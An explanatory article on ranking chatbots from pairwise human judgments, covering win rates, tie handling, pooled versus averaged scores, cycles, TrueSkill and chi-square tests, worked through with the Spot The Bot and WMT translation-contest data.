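# Ranking chatbots from pairwise human judgments: win rates, chi-square tests and bootstrap ranking ranges

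## The judgments and the statistics behind the method

Pairwise human evaluation ranks chatbots by having people compare two systems at a time. A system's win rate against another is the share of decisive judgments (those that prefer one of the two) that it wins. Evaluators rank the systems by mean win rate, the plain average of a system's win rates against all the others. Other judges or conversations would have produced a somewhat different order, so careful evaluators also report a ranking range, the lowest and highest rank a system could plausibly hold.

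In *Spot The Bot*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) ranked five chatbots this way on conversations about emotional situations. A system built on the language model BERT came second with a mean win rate of 0.59, and one built on GPT-2 came third with 0.50. Both got the range 2–3. The data therefore make first and fourth place implausible for either system, but do not settle which of the two is second. They also do not show that the two systems' true scores are equal. One may well be better, and a larger test might have revealed it.

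Those chatbots are long out of date, but people still make statements of this form about newer ones. On Arena, a public site where visitors chat with models and vote between them, the two leading models scored 1507 ±5 and 1505 ±4 in the first week of September 2026. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of the standings, treated the two-point gap as within the margin of error.

### Why people compare in pairs

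In a pairwise judgment, one person decides which of two systems is better, or that neither is, which counts as a tie. Arena visitors type their own prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, or press a button for "tie" or "both are bad". Machine-translation contests have shown judges five translations at once and asked for a ranking. Bojar, Buck and colleagues (2013), in *Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, explain how to split such a ranking into pairs. Five different ranks give 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 decisive judgments. If three of the five translations share a rank, three of those ten judgments become ties and seven remain decisive.

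The obvious alternative is a rating scale, and translation evaluators used one for years. Judges gave each sentence a mark from 1 to 5 for fluency and another for adequacy (how much of the meaning survived). Nobody told them how many grammatical errors separate a 3 from a 4. Many made up their own rules, or used the marks as a roundabout way of ranking. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, therefore ran scoring and ranking side by side and measured how well judges agreed, using a statistic called kappa:

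κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is the proportion of cases in which two judges agree, and P(E) is the proportion in which they would agree by chance. When ranking sentences, judges agreed 58.2% of the time. With three possible verdicts per pair, they would agree a third of the time by chance, so κ = (0.582 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.373. Kappa for the five-point scales was only 0.250 for fluency and 0.226 for adequacy. Part of that gap might arise because "better, same or worse" leaves less room to differ than five marks do. But when the team converted the marks into comparisons afterwards, kappa rose only to 0.281 and 0.307, so asking people to compare seems to help in itself. Ranking was also faster, at 20 seconds a sentence against 26, though judges gave two marks in those 26 seconds.

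Comparing in pairs reduces disagreement between judges, but much of it remains. A kappa of 0.373 is not high, and later contests brought no lasting improvement. Bojar and colleagues give values between 0.324 and 0.494 for the 2011 contest, but only 0.168 to 0.299 across the ten translation tasks of 2013, when paid crowdworkers mostly agreed less than researchers did. These figures are only roughly comparable with the 0.373 of 2007, because Bojar and colleagues estimated chance agreement from the data instead of fixing it at a third.

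Evidence from text generation supports the same conclusion, though comparing outputs accounted for only part of the gain in consistency. In *RankME*, Novikova and colleagues (2018) had crowdworkers judge three systems that turn structured data into sentences. Quality ratings on a six-point scale had a consistency of 0.41, where 1 would be perfect. Consistency rose to 0.60 when workers could give any number relative to a reference sentence, and to 0.68 when they also ranked the competing outputs against each other. Most of the improvement for quality therefore came from changing the scale. For naturalness, the two changes contributed equally, raising consistency from 0.12 to 0.27 and then to 0.42.

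On a public website, the practical argument for pairwise comparison is probably the stronger one. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out that strangers will not share a grading rubric, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) add that absolute ratings shift as the pool of judges changes, and that the first system a judge sees affects how they rate the rest.

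Pairwise comparison has its own drawbacks. With b systems there are b(b − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 15 for six systems and 1,225 for fifty, and a new system has to be compared with the existing ones before it can be ranked. When Smith and colleagues compared five ways of evaluating chatbots, none was best in every case. Rating one model at a time worked well for otherwise similar models that differed slightly in quality, such as two sizes of the same design. Pairwise results are also only relative, so a chatbot can rank first in a pool of bad chatbots.

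### Sampling error and resampling, with a coin

Deciding whether a chatbot that won 58 of 100 decisive judgments is better than its opponent is like deciding whether a coin that landed heads in 58 of 100 tosses is biased.

Sampling error is the gap between the share in a sample and the true share, which arises because the sample is finite. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives exactly 50 heads only about 8% of the time, but it gives between 40 and 60 heads about 96% of the time. Halving the typical gap takes four times as many tosses.

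The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no difference. For the coin, it is that heads and tails are equally likely. For two chatbots, it is that they are equally good, so each has a probability of one half of winning a decisive judgment.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. For 58 heads in 100 tosses, this is the probability of getting 58 or more heads, or 42 or fewer, which is about 0.13. Evaluators conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so 58 heads is not significant, but 61 is (p is about 0.035). The p-value also depends heavily on sample size. With 580 heads in 1,000 tosses, the share of heads is the same, but p is less than one in a million. A p-value of 0.13 does not mean there is a 13% chance that the coin is fair. A p-value above 0.05 also does not show that the coin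 is fair, just as a shared range of 2–3 does not show that two chatbots are equal.

A confidence interval gives the range of true values that are plausible given the data. The usual 95% formula for a share s from n tosses is s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). For 58 heads in 100 tosses, this gives 0.58 ± 0.097, or roughly 0.48 to 0.68. The 95% describes the procedure, not this one interval. If someone repeated the hundred tosses many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. Statisticians call that frequency the interval's coverage.

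Resampling gives a similar answer without the formula. You could write the 100 results on slips of paper, 58 marked heads and 42 marked tails, and put them in a bag. You would then draw a slip, note the result and put it back, repeating this until you had a new sample of 100. It might contain 55 heads, or 63. After drawing 1,000 such samples, you would sort their shares of heads and drop the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The remaining shares would run from about 0.48 to 0.68. This method, called the bootstrap, is useful for rankings because it works where no simple formula exists. A chatbot's rank depends on all its opponents' results as well as its own, but a computer can easily recompute the ranks for each new sample. If the original tosses were unrepresentative, resampling cannot correct for that, because it draws only on those tosses.

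### From translation contests to the Arena leaderboard

The method comes from machine translation. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, used the bootstrap to test whether a difference between two systems' automatic scores on a test set reflects a true difference in quality. The annual Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) added human ranking in 2007. Koehn (2012), in *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns*, objected that a single definitive order hides its uncertainty, and proposed bootstrap ranking ranges. WMT adopted them in 2013, when it gathered 942,840 pairwise judgments, about nine times the previous year's total, and reported clusters, which are groups of systems whose ranking ranges overlap directly or through other systems. The E2E challenge, a contest between programs that write restaurant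 descriptions from data, applied clusters and ranges to language generation, as Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2018) report in *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge*. Spot The Bot then took its win rate from WMT and its ranking procedure from E2E. The same year, Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020), in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, also adapted WMT's scoring to chatbots. Arena, which began collecting votes in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, is less closely related. It uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, but it also turns pairwise judgments into ranks that allow for uncertainty. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes. In June 2026, Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that every major AI lab used Arena and that its paid evaluation service was bringing in 100 million dollars a year.

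The meaning of "better" has changed across evaluations. WMT judges chose the better translation, and Arena visitors choose the answer they prefer. In Spot The Bot, the better chatbot is the one that more often passes for a person.

### The running example: Spot The Bot

The usual way to test a chatbot in 2020 was to have people talk to it and then rate it. That was slow, and the conversations were often poor. The organisers of ConvAI2, a chatbot contest, discarded half of theirs. Deriu and colleagues instead let the bots talk to each other and asked crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the transcripts. Judging took 18 to 26 seconds on average, while a conversation with a bot took two to four minutes. Smith and colleagues advise some scepticism about such transcripts, because no human steers the conversation to find out how the bot copes.

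For every pair of bots, the team generated 45 conversations, each starting from a randomly chosen opening between two humans. Workers saw only a segment of a conversation, meaning its first few exchanges, where an exchange is one turn from each party. The team cut segments of three lengths from each conversation. A very short segment gives a judge little evidence, while in a long one nearly every bot is recognizable as a bot. The team had also tried a game in which workers revealed the conversation turn by turn and decided when they had seen enough. Some guessed after a single exchange and others revealed everything before deciding, so the team kept to fixed lengths.

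The worker labels each of the two parties human, bot or unsure, and the comparison follows from the labels. Human beats unsure, and unsure beats bot. If the labels match, the result is a tie. This means that two bots that both fool the worker and two bots that both fail produce the same tie. (Workers also said directly which party was more fluent, more sensible and more specific, but those answers do not enter the main ranking.)

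Two workers judged each segment and each verdict counted separately, so a pair of bots could collect at most 45 × 3 × 2 = 270 pairwise judgments. Six of them come from each conversation, so they are not independent of one another. The team ran the test in three domains, each a published collection of human conversations with its own pool of bots:

| Domain | Kind of conversation | Bots | Pairs | Exchanges shown | Judgments at most |
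|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dailydialog | Everyday situations, from sites for learners of English | 4 | 6 | 2, 3 or 5 | 1,620 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | One person describes a situation, the other responds | 5 | 10 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2,700 |
| PersonaChat | Two people with assigned personas get acquainted | 6 | 15 | 2, 3 or 5 | 4,050 |

Every pool included one deliberately weak model, which the team had trained only briefly, to check that the method would put it last.

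The team included some conversations between two humans. These keep workers from concluding that everyone is a bot, and they show how often workers judge a real person to be human, which is the highest rate a bot could be expected to reach. An attentive worker might have noticed that the two parties were always both human or both bots. The team checked whether workers gave both parties the same label more often than chance would produce, and found no sign that they did.

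The team handed out conversations in batches of 20 and limited each worker to three batches so that a few busy workers wouldn't dominate the results. Different workers judged the different segments of a conversation. The paper lists 32 annotators for Empathetic Dialogues, who could have judged at most 1,920 segments at 60 each, fewer than the 2,700 in the table. The paper doesn't explain the difference or state how many judgments each pair received, so 270 is best read as an upper limit per pair.

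The number of decisive judgments is much lower still. In Dailydialog, 72% of judgments on the shortest segments were ties, rising to 75% and then 81% on longer segments as judges recognized more of the bots. If those shares hold for a typical pair, a full set of 270 judgments contains only about 65 decisive ones. With so few, the win rate between two equally good bots can differ from one half by 12 percentage points through chance alone.

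## Turning judgments into win rates and an order

Spot The Bot ranks the labels from best to worst as human, unsure and bot, and the bot with the better label wins the judgment. Of the nine possible combinations of two labels, three are wins for one bot, three are wins for the other and three are ties. The rule records which bot did better but not by how much. For example, against an opponent labeled "bot", a bot gets one win whether it was labeled "human" or "unsure".

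Deriu and colleagues then count the wins for each pair. If W(i,j) is the number of times bot i beats bot j, the win rate of i against j is

W(i,j) / (W(i,j) + W(j,i))

Suppose two bots are compared in 270 judgments. One wins 44, the other wins 22, and 204 are ties. The win rates exclude ties, so they are 44/66 = 0.67 and 22/66 = 0.33. The two rates always sum to 1, so one half of the win-rate matrix determines the other. The paper reports the rates without the counts, so a reader cannot recover the number of ties.

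Short segments produce fewer ties than long ones, so they carry more weight when judgments on all lengths are counted together. With 90 judgments at each length and the tie shares from Dailydialog, the shortest segments would yield about 25 decisive judgments, the middle ones 23 and the longest 17. The win rates therefore give extra weight to the impression a bot makes in its first two exchanges.

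### The three matrices

Each cell below shows how often the bot on the left beat the bot at the top. The GPT-2 and BERT bots build on pretrained language models, while the seq2seq (sequence-to-sequence) bot is an older kind of neural network the team trained from scratch. "Weak" is the model the team deliberately undertrained. The last column gives each bot's mean win rate, recomputed from the printed cells.

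| Dailydialog | GPT-2 | BERT | Seq2seq | Weak | Printed mean | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | – | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.790 |
| BERT | 0.33 | – | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.650 |
| Seq2seq | 0.23 | 0.21 | – | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.393 |
| Weak | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.26 | – | 0.16 | 0.167 |

The other two pools include Blender, a chatbot that came out in 2020.

| Empathetic Dialogues | Blender | BERT | GPT-2 | Seq2seq | Weak | Printed mean | Recomputed |
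|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blender | – | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.873 |
| BERT | 0.18 | – | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.598 |
| GPT-2 | 0.17 | 0.49 | – | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Seq2seq | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.39 | – | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.338 |
| Weak | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.37 | – | 0.19 | 0.193 |

Three of the PersonaChat bots came from the ConvAI2 contest: Lost in Conversation (LC), KVMemNN (KV) and a bot from Huggingface (HF).

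| PersonaChat | Blender | LC | KV | HF | BERT | Weak | Printed mean | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blender | – | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.750 |
| LC | 0.44 | – | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.668 |
| KV | 0.32 | 0.46 | – | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.640 |
| HF | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 | – | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.462 |
| BERT | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.37 | – | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.358 |
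| Weak | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.25 | – | 0.12 | 0.122 |

All the printed means except the one for Lost in Conversation match the rows if they are truncated to two decimals instead of rounded. Lost in Conversation's five win rates sum to 3.34, which gives a mean of 0.67, not 0.69. Rounding in the cells cannot explain the gap, because it shifts a mean by at most 0.005. The two win rates for each pair of bots sum to 1, so the six means must sum to 3. The recomputed means do, but the printed ones sum to 3.01, even though truncation lowered several of them. Deriu and colleagues also print 0.69 in the preprint. The error does not affect the order, but it makes the lead over KVMemNN look like 0.05 instead of 0.03.

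KVMemNN's position conflicts with an earlier result. In ConvAI2, Lost in Conversation and the Huggingface bot were the top-rated systems, and KVMemNN was the baseline. In Spot The Bot, KVMemNN won 77% of its decisive judgments against the Huggingface bot and finished well above it. Deriu and colleagues note the conflict without explaining it. One possible reason is that the two evaluations asked different questions. In ConvAI2, as Lee and colleagues describe it, people chatted with a bot and then rated from 1 to 4 how much they had enjoyed it, while Spot The Bot tested whether a bot could pass for a person.

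A bot's mean win rate also depends on which other bots are in the pool. In Empathetic Dialogues, the BERT bot leads the GPT-2 bot by almost 0.10, yet the decisive judgments between the two split 51 to 49. The BERT bot leads because it beat the two weakest bots more often. Without those two, the means would be 0.345 and 0.33. Similarly, most of Lost in Conversation's lead over KVMemNN comes from its better results against Blender. Without Blender, their means would be 0.725 and 0.72.

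### Dropping ties

The translation contest WMT did not always drop ties. Until 2011 it scored a system by the share of comparisons in which judges found it better than or equal to its opponent, so a tie counted in favour of both. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, showed what this did to two English-to-Czech systems from the 2010 contest, each with about 1,500 comparisons:

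| Score | CU-BOJAR | PC-TRANS |
|---|---|---|
| (Wins + ties) / all comparisons | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| Wins / all comparisons | 45.0% | 49.4% |
| Wins / (wins + losses) | 56.7% | 56.6% |

CU-BOJAR leads when a tie counts as a win and PC-TRANS leads when a tie counts as a loss, because CU-BOJAR tied in about 21% of its comparisons and PC-TRANS in only 13%. PC-TRANS was a commercial product, tuned by hand over a long period with resources very different from those of the other entrants, so its output seldom resembled theirs. The last row, which can be calculated from the other two, drops ties and puts the two systems almost level.

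The old score therefore rewarded systems for being similar to others in the contest. Four closely related systems seemed to benefit from this in the preliminary results for 2011. They scored above a rival when ties counted as wins, but below it when only outright wins counted. Bojar and colleagues recommended wins / (wins + losses) because it doesn't favour systems that tie often or systems that tie rarely.

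Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014), in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, object that ties are evidence too, and that if judges nearly always find two systems equivalent, that should affect the ranking. They also repeat Hopkins and May's earlier point that if you have to throw out data to keep a model unbiased, the problem may lie in the model.

Suppose one chatbot wins 8 of 270 judgments, loses 2 and ties 260, while another wins 216, loses 54 and never ties. Both get a win rate of 0.80 because the win rate ignores ties. If each tie counted as half a win for both sides, the scores would be 0.51 and 0.80, which better reflect what the judges thought.

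Dropping ties can give a chatbot a higher win rate against an opponent it beat less often, as happened in results from Lee and colleagues. On conversations written for learners of English, Blender won 79% of its judgments against DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit threads, and lost 10%. Against a seq2seq bot it won 60% and lost 5%, with far more ties. Without the ties, its win rates are 0.89 and 0.92, so the seq2seq bot looks like the easier opponent even though Blender beat it less often. For this reason, the team also reports wins / (wins + losses + ties) alongside the usual score.

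How much the objection matters depends on what a tie means. When a judge reads two answers and calls them equally good, dropping the tie loses evidence that the two bots are close. In Spot The Bot, many ties on the longer segments probably come from workers who recognized both bots as bots, which doesn't mean the two are equally good.

### Pooling, averaging and counting violations

Evaluators still have to turn a table of pairwise results into one ranking. The score that Bojar and colleagues proposed in 2011 divides a system's total wins by the sum of its wins and losses against all opponents. The mean win rate is the average of the system's separate win rates against each opponent. The two scores are identical if a system has the same number of decisive judgments against every opponent, but otherwise they can differ widely.

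Pooling all of a chatbot's judgments into one win rate can make equally good chatbots score differently, because the result depends on how often each one faced each rival. If a chatbot wins 40% of 90 judgments against a strong rival and 90% of 10 judgments against a weak one, its pooled win rate is (36 + 9)/100 = 0.45, while the average of its two win rates is (0.40 + 0.90)/2 = 0.65. An equally good chatbot with 10 judgments against the strong rival and 90 against the weak one has a pooled win rate of (4 + 81)/100 = 0.85, but its average is still 0.65.

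At WMT, a system's score depended partly on which opponents it met by chance. To catch careless judges, the organisers entered the human reference translation as another system. In 2010, judges rated it at least as good as its opponent about 96% of the time, so meeting it more often lowered a system's score. Removing the reference helps, but Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, pointed out that any strong entrant has the same effect. Two commercial online systems were at or near the top in every task, so meeting them often also lowered a system's score.

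Koehn proposed averaging as the remedy and described the result as the expected chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. The printed formula divides by the number of systems, n, but it should divide by n − 1 to match that description. The error seems to be only in the formula, because the published scores for 13 English-to-Czech systems sum to 6.5, as they would with n − 1. The drawback of averaging is that it gives a rate from 10 judgments as much weight as a rate from 90. In the example above, one changed verdict against the weak rival would move the average by 0.05, while one against the strong rival would move it by less than 0.006.

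Published accounts disagree about when WMT switched from the pooled score to the average. Koehn writes that the 2012 contest used the pooled score, but Sakaguchi and colleagues write that the 2012 and 2013 contests both used the average. They credit the average to Bojar and colleagues, whose 2011 paper recommends only wins / (wins + losses).

Lopez had a more basic complaint. Pooled scores compare systems on different sentences, different opponents and different judges. If you want to know whether A is better than B, the most reliable evidence is the set of judgments in which somebody compared A with B. Lopez therefore looked for the order that contradicts as few of those direct comparisons as possible:

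1. For each pair, subtract the loser's wins from the winner's wins to get a margin.
2. For any proposed order, add up the margins of all pairs that it puts the wrong way round.
3. Choose the order with the smallest total.

A small example from the paper shows the error this corrects. Four systems rank in the order A, B, C, D, and the better system wins every comparison. B is compared with A three times and with C and D once each, so its pooled score is 2/5. C is compared with A and B once each and with D twice, so its pooled score is 2/4. Pooling puts C above B, although B beat C. Lopez's method and the mean win rate both give the right order, with mean win rates of 0.67 for B and 0.33 for C.

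Finding the best order can be slow, because ten systems have more than three million possible orders and no known algorithm is fast in every case. Lopez's program still completed 25 ranking tasks from the 2010 and 2011 contests in a few minutes. Its orders violated 396 judgments in total, compared with 1,140 for the orders from the official WMT score and 979 for those from the pooled score without ties.

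Those totals are weak evidence for Lopez's method, because it minimises violations and so was bound to have the fewest, and nobody knows the true order of the real systems. But the ratio scores did give one result that is hard to defend. In the 2011 English-to-Czech task, both the official and the pooled score put a system called CU-MARECEK third, although it beat every other entrant head to head.

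Koehn tested all three methods in a simulation, where the true order is known. Each run created 15 imaginary systems with average qualities spread evenly between 0 and 10. For each simulated ranking, the program picked five systems, drew the quality of one translation from each, and recorded the ten pairwise results, with no ties. Translation quality was normally distributed around the system's average, with a variance of 10. The error is the share of system pairs that a method puts in the wrong order.

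| Judgments | Pooled wins | Mean win rate | Lopez's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13.2% | 13.1% | 17.6% |
| 50,000 | 6.4% | 6.4% | 17.6% (as printed) |

With 10,000 judgments, the mean win rate misorders about 14 of the 105 pairs, and Lopez's method misorders about 18. The paper gives 17.6% for Lopez's method at both sample sizes, which may be a copying error, since five times as much data should reduce the number of misordered pairs.

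Lopez and the others disagree mainly about whether results against third parties should count when comparing A with B. In the simulation they clearly help, because 10,000 judgments give only about 95 direct comparisons per pair, and results against the other 13 systems add a lot of information. But the simulation assumes that every system has a single underlying quality, which is when third-party results are most informative. It also picks opponents at random, so each system faces a roughly even mix of opponents. Pooling and averaging have near-identical errors under these conditions, but this is little evidence about how they compare when the mix is uneven, where averaging should do better.

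### Cycles

Sometimes no order fits all the pairwise results. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the results form a cycle, and any order contradicts at least one of them.

Cycles were common in the translation contests. Of Lopez's 25 tasks, the eight with only a handful of systems had no cycles, but 16 of the other 17 did. The worst case was French-to-English in 2010, with 24 systems and the reference, where even the best order violated 61 judgments.

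Chatbots produce cycles too. Lee and colleagues had three or more workers judge each pair of replies to 200 short prompts. The seq2seq bot beat Blender by 37% to 35%, Blender beat DialoGPT by 40% to 36%, and DialoGPT beat the seq2seq bot by 72% to 19%. The rest were ties. As win rates, with means over just these three bots:

| | DialoGPT | Blender | Seq2seq | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | – | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
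| Blender | 0.53 | – | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Seq2seq | 0.21 | 0.51 | – | 0.36 |

The methods now give different winners. DialoGPT has the highest mean win rate because it beat the seq2seq bot heavily. Lopez's method puts Blender first because the order Blender, DialoGPT, seq2seq contradicts only the 37–35 result, a margin of two percentage points, whereas putting DialoGPT first contradicts the 40–36 result as well.

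This cycle is probably noise. Neither of the two narrow margins was statistically significant. When Lee and colleagues checked the comparison between the seq2seq bot and Blender by hand, they found 54 cases where a worker had chosen the clearly worse reply, all by the same seven workers. In a contest with many closely matched systems, a few pairs will usually be ordered wrongly by chance, which is enough to create cycles.

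But a cycle can also reflect real disagreement among judges. Suppose a third of judges rank three systems A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Collecting more judgments would only make the cycle more certain, and any single ranking would hide that disagreement.

A single order also doesn't show the size of the wins. The full set that the cycle comes from has ten entrants, including two sets of replies written by people. Blender beat eight of its nine opponents, more than any other entrant, but its wins were so narrow that its mean win rate was only 0.53, compared with 0.63 for DialoGPT. Whether Blender was the best bot therefore depends on whether you count match-ups won or judgments won.

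The Spot The Bot matrices contain no cycles. In all three tables, every number above the diagonal is greater than 0.5, so each bot beat every bot listed below it. Lopez's method would return the same orders as the mean win rate. But some of those numbers are very close to 0.5. With slightly different judgments, the 0.51 between the BERT and GPT-2 bots could easily have been 0.49.

### TrueSkill

TrueSkill is a rating algorithm for players on Xbox Live, Microsoft's gaming network. Sakaguchi and colleagues adapted it to translation systems. It works through the judgments one at a time, takes the strength of the opponent into account and makes use of ties. (Arena's Bradley–Terry scores also allow for the strength of opponents.)

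Each system has a mean μ, the current estimate of its skill, and a variance σ², which measures the uncertainty in that estimate. In the WMT version, every system starts with μ = 0 and σ = 0.5. Suppose system 1 beats system 2.

1. Take the difference between the current means, t = μ₁ − μ₂.
2. Add up the uncertainty: c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂². The constant β stands for how much a system's performance varies from one judgment to the next.
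3. Compute the surprise, v = N(x)/Φ(x), where x = (t − ε)/c. N(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x, Φ(x) is the area under the curve to the left of x, and ε is the margin within which the model expects a tie. If the winner was already well ahead, v is small. If the winner was behind, v is large.
4. Raise μ₁ by (σ₁²/c) × v and lower μ₂ by (σ₂²/c) × v.
5. Reduce both variances, because each judgment adds information. System 1's variance becomes σ₁² × (1 − (σ₁²/c²) × w), where w = v × (v + x), and system 2's shrinks in the same way.

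A tie uses a different formula for v, which pulls the two means together. To see the sizes involved, take two systems at their starting variance, with ε = 0.25 as in the WMT version and β = 0.5, which makes c exactly 1:

| Verdict | Change in each mean |
|---|---|
| Win for a system whose mean was 1 higher | 0.10 |
| Win between systems with the same mean | 0.24 |
| Win for a system whose mean was 1 lower | 0.43 |
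| Tie between systems whose means were 1 apart | 0.24, towards each other |
| Tie between systems with the same mean | None |

An upset moves the means more than four times as far as an expected win. A system's mean also moves farther when its variance is higher. If a newcomer with a variance of 0.25 meets an established system with a variance of 0.05, the newcomer's mean moves five times as far as the established system's. As the tie rows show, ties also affect the scores, so the objection about discarded data doesn't apply. A long run of ties keeps two systems' scores close together.

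The weakness of processing judgments one at a time is that their order affects the final scores. An upset early on, when the variances are large, moves the scores more than the same upset later. The original algorithm also deliberately gives recent games more weight because players improve. Since translation systems don't improve during a contest, Sakaguchi and colleagues switched off that setting and made β grow with the number of judgments (β = 0.025 × number of judgments × σ²).

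That makes each step small, which reduces the effect of the order in which judgments are processed without removing it. It also makes the size of a step depend less on how unexpected the result is. With 1,000 judgments, β is 6.25, and at the starting variances a win between systems with the same mean moves each score by 0.023. When the means are 1 apart, an upset moves the scores only about 1.2 times as far as an expected win.

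Sakaguchi and colleagues tested how well each method's scores predicted new verdicts (first better, second better or tie) from the 2013 contest. After learning from 400 judgments, TrueSkill predicted 47.9% correctly and the mean win rate 46.5%. After 6,400 judgments, they predicted 49.5% and 48.7%. A method that always makes the same prediction for a given pair could reach at most 52.5%. TrueSkill's advantage is modest and shrinks with more data. Part of it may come from the choice of training pairs rather than the scoring, because TrueSkill also selected the pairs it learned from, while the mean win rate learned from a random selection.

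WMT later ranked its systems with this version of TrueSkill, according to Lee and colleagues. The E2E challenge also used it, and Dušek and colleagues publish the scores. For overall quality, the 21 systems scored from 0.300 down to −0.457, based on 2,979 rankings of five outputs each. Only the differences between such scores are meaningful, since zero is the score every system starts with rather than a standard of quality.

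Spot The Bot's use of TrueSkill is less clear. Deriu and colleagues describe it in one sentence, stating that TrueSkill generates the ranking "based on the win rate". Their results table gives mean win rates but no TrueSkill scores. TrueSkill normally takes individual verdicts, not rates, so it is unclear what input they used and whether it included ties. The paper also does not specify the starting values, β, the tie margin or the order of the judgments.

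The printed order matches the mean win rates in all three domains. TrueSkill would very probably give the same order where the gaps are wide. For close pairs, such as Lost in Conversation and KVMemNN, the unspecified choices could determine which bot ranks higher.

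## Testing a single pair with the chi-square test

In the PersonaChat pool, Lost in Conversation won 54% of its decisive judgments against KVMemNN. That could reflect a real difference or chance, and the percentage alone doesn't show which is more plausible. A chi-square test compares each system's wins with the number expected if there were no difference.

Suppose one system wins W decisive judgments and loses L, for a total of N = W + L. Under the null hypothesis that the two systems are equal, each should win about half of them, or N/2. For each system, take the gap between the observed and expected counts, square it and divide by the expected count. The test statistic is the sum of the two results:

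χ² = (W − N/2)² / (N/2) + (L − N/2)² / (N/2)

Since N/2 lies halfway between W and L, both gaps have the size (W − L)/2. Each term is therefore (W − L)²/(2N), and the sum simplifies to

χ² = (W − L)² / (W + L)

If r is the win rate, then W − L = N(2r − 1), which gives a second form:

χ² = N(2r − 1)²

Twice as many judgments at the same win rate double the statistic. A win rate twice as far from one half quadruples it.

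If the null hypothesis is true and N is not too small, χ² is distributed approximately like the square of a standard normal variable, which exceeds 1.96² = 3.84 only 5% of the time. A result is significant at the 5% level if χ² is above 3.84. The printed table *χ2 distribution critical values* gives the same figure, along with 6.63 for the 1% level and 10.83 for 0.1%. These values are for one degree of freedom, which applies here because L is fixed once N and W are known.

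With 60 wins in 100 decisive judgments, χ² = (60 − 40)²/100 = 4.0 and the p-value is about 0.046, just below the 0.05 threshold. With 54 wins in 100, χ² = (54 − 46)²/100 = 0.64 and the p-value is about 0.42, so a split at least this uneven would be common between two equal systems.

Setting χ² to 3.84 and solving for N gives the number of decisive judgments at which an observed win rate becomes significant:

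| Observed win rate | Decisive judgments |
|---|---|
| 0.67 | about 33 |
| 0.56 | about 267 |
| 0.54 | about 600 |
| 0.51 | about 9,600 |

These numbers are too low for planning a study, because a system with a true win rate of 0.54 will have an observed win rate below 0.54 in about half of all samples.

### The Spot The Bot matrices

Deriu and colleagues tested every win rate in their matrices and report that most were significant. They don't say how many decisive judgments each pair received, but the tie shares in Dailydialog suggested about 65 for a typical pair. The table shows the eight win rates closest to one half, with the number of decisive judgments each would need to be significant and the χ² it would have with 65.

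| Domain | Pair | Win rate | Judgments needed | χ² with 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | BERT – GPT-2 | 0.51 | 9,600 | 0.03 |
| PersonaChat | Lost in Conversation – KVMemNN | 0.54 | 600 | 0.42 |
| PersonaChat | Blender – Lost in Conversation | 0.56 | 267 | 0.94 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | GPT-2 – seq2seq | 0.61 | 79 | 3.15 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | Seq2seq – weak | 0.63 | 57 | 4.39 |
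| PersonaChat | Huggingface – BERT | 0.63 | 57 | 4.39 |
| Dailydialog | GPT-2 – BERT | 0.67 | 33 | 7.51 |
| PersonaChat | Blender – KVMemNN | 0.68 | 30 | 8.42 |

The other 23 win rates are all 0.72 or higher and need at most 20 decisive judgments to be significant. If every pair had 65 decisive judgments, 27 of the 31 results would be significant, which is consistent with the paper's statement that most are. The estimate of 65 is less certain outside Dailydialog because the paper doesn't report the share of ties for the other two domains.

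The first two pairs in the table could not have reached significance even if all 270 possible judgments had been decisive, and Deriu and colleagues describe both as not significantly different. Blender's result against Lost in Conversation was very probably not significant either. Even if the printed 0.56 was rounded down from just under 0.565, significance would require about 227 decisive judgments, so no more than 16% of the 270 judgments could be ties. In Dailydialog, the share of ties never fell below 72%. The paper still ranks Blender alone in first place, because a ranking also depends on both bots' results against the other bots.

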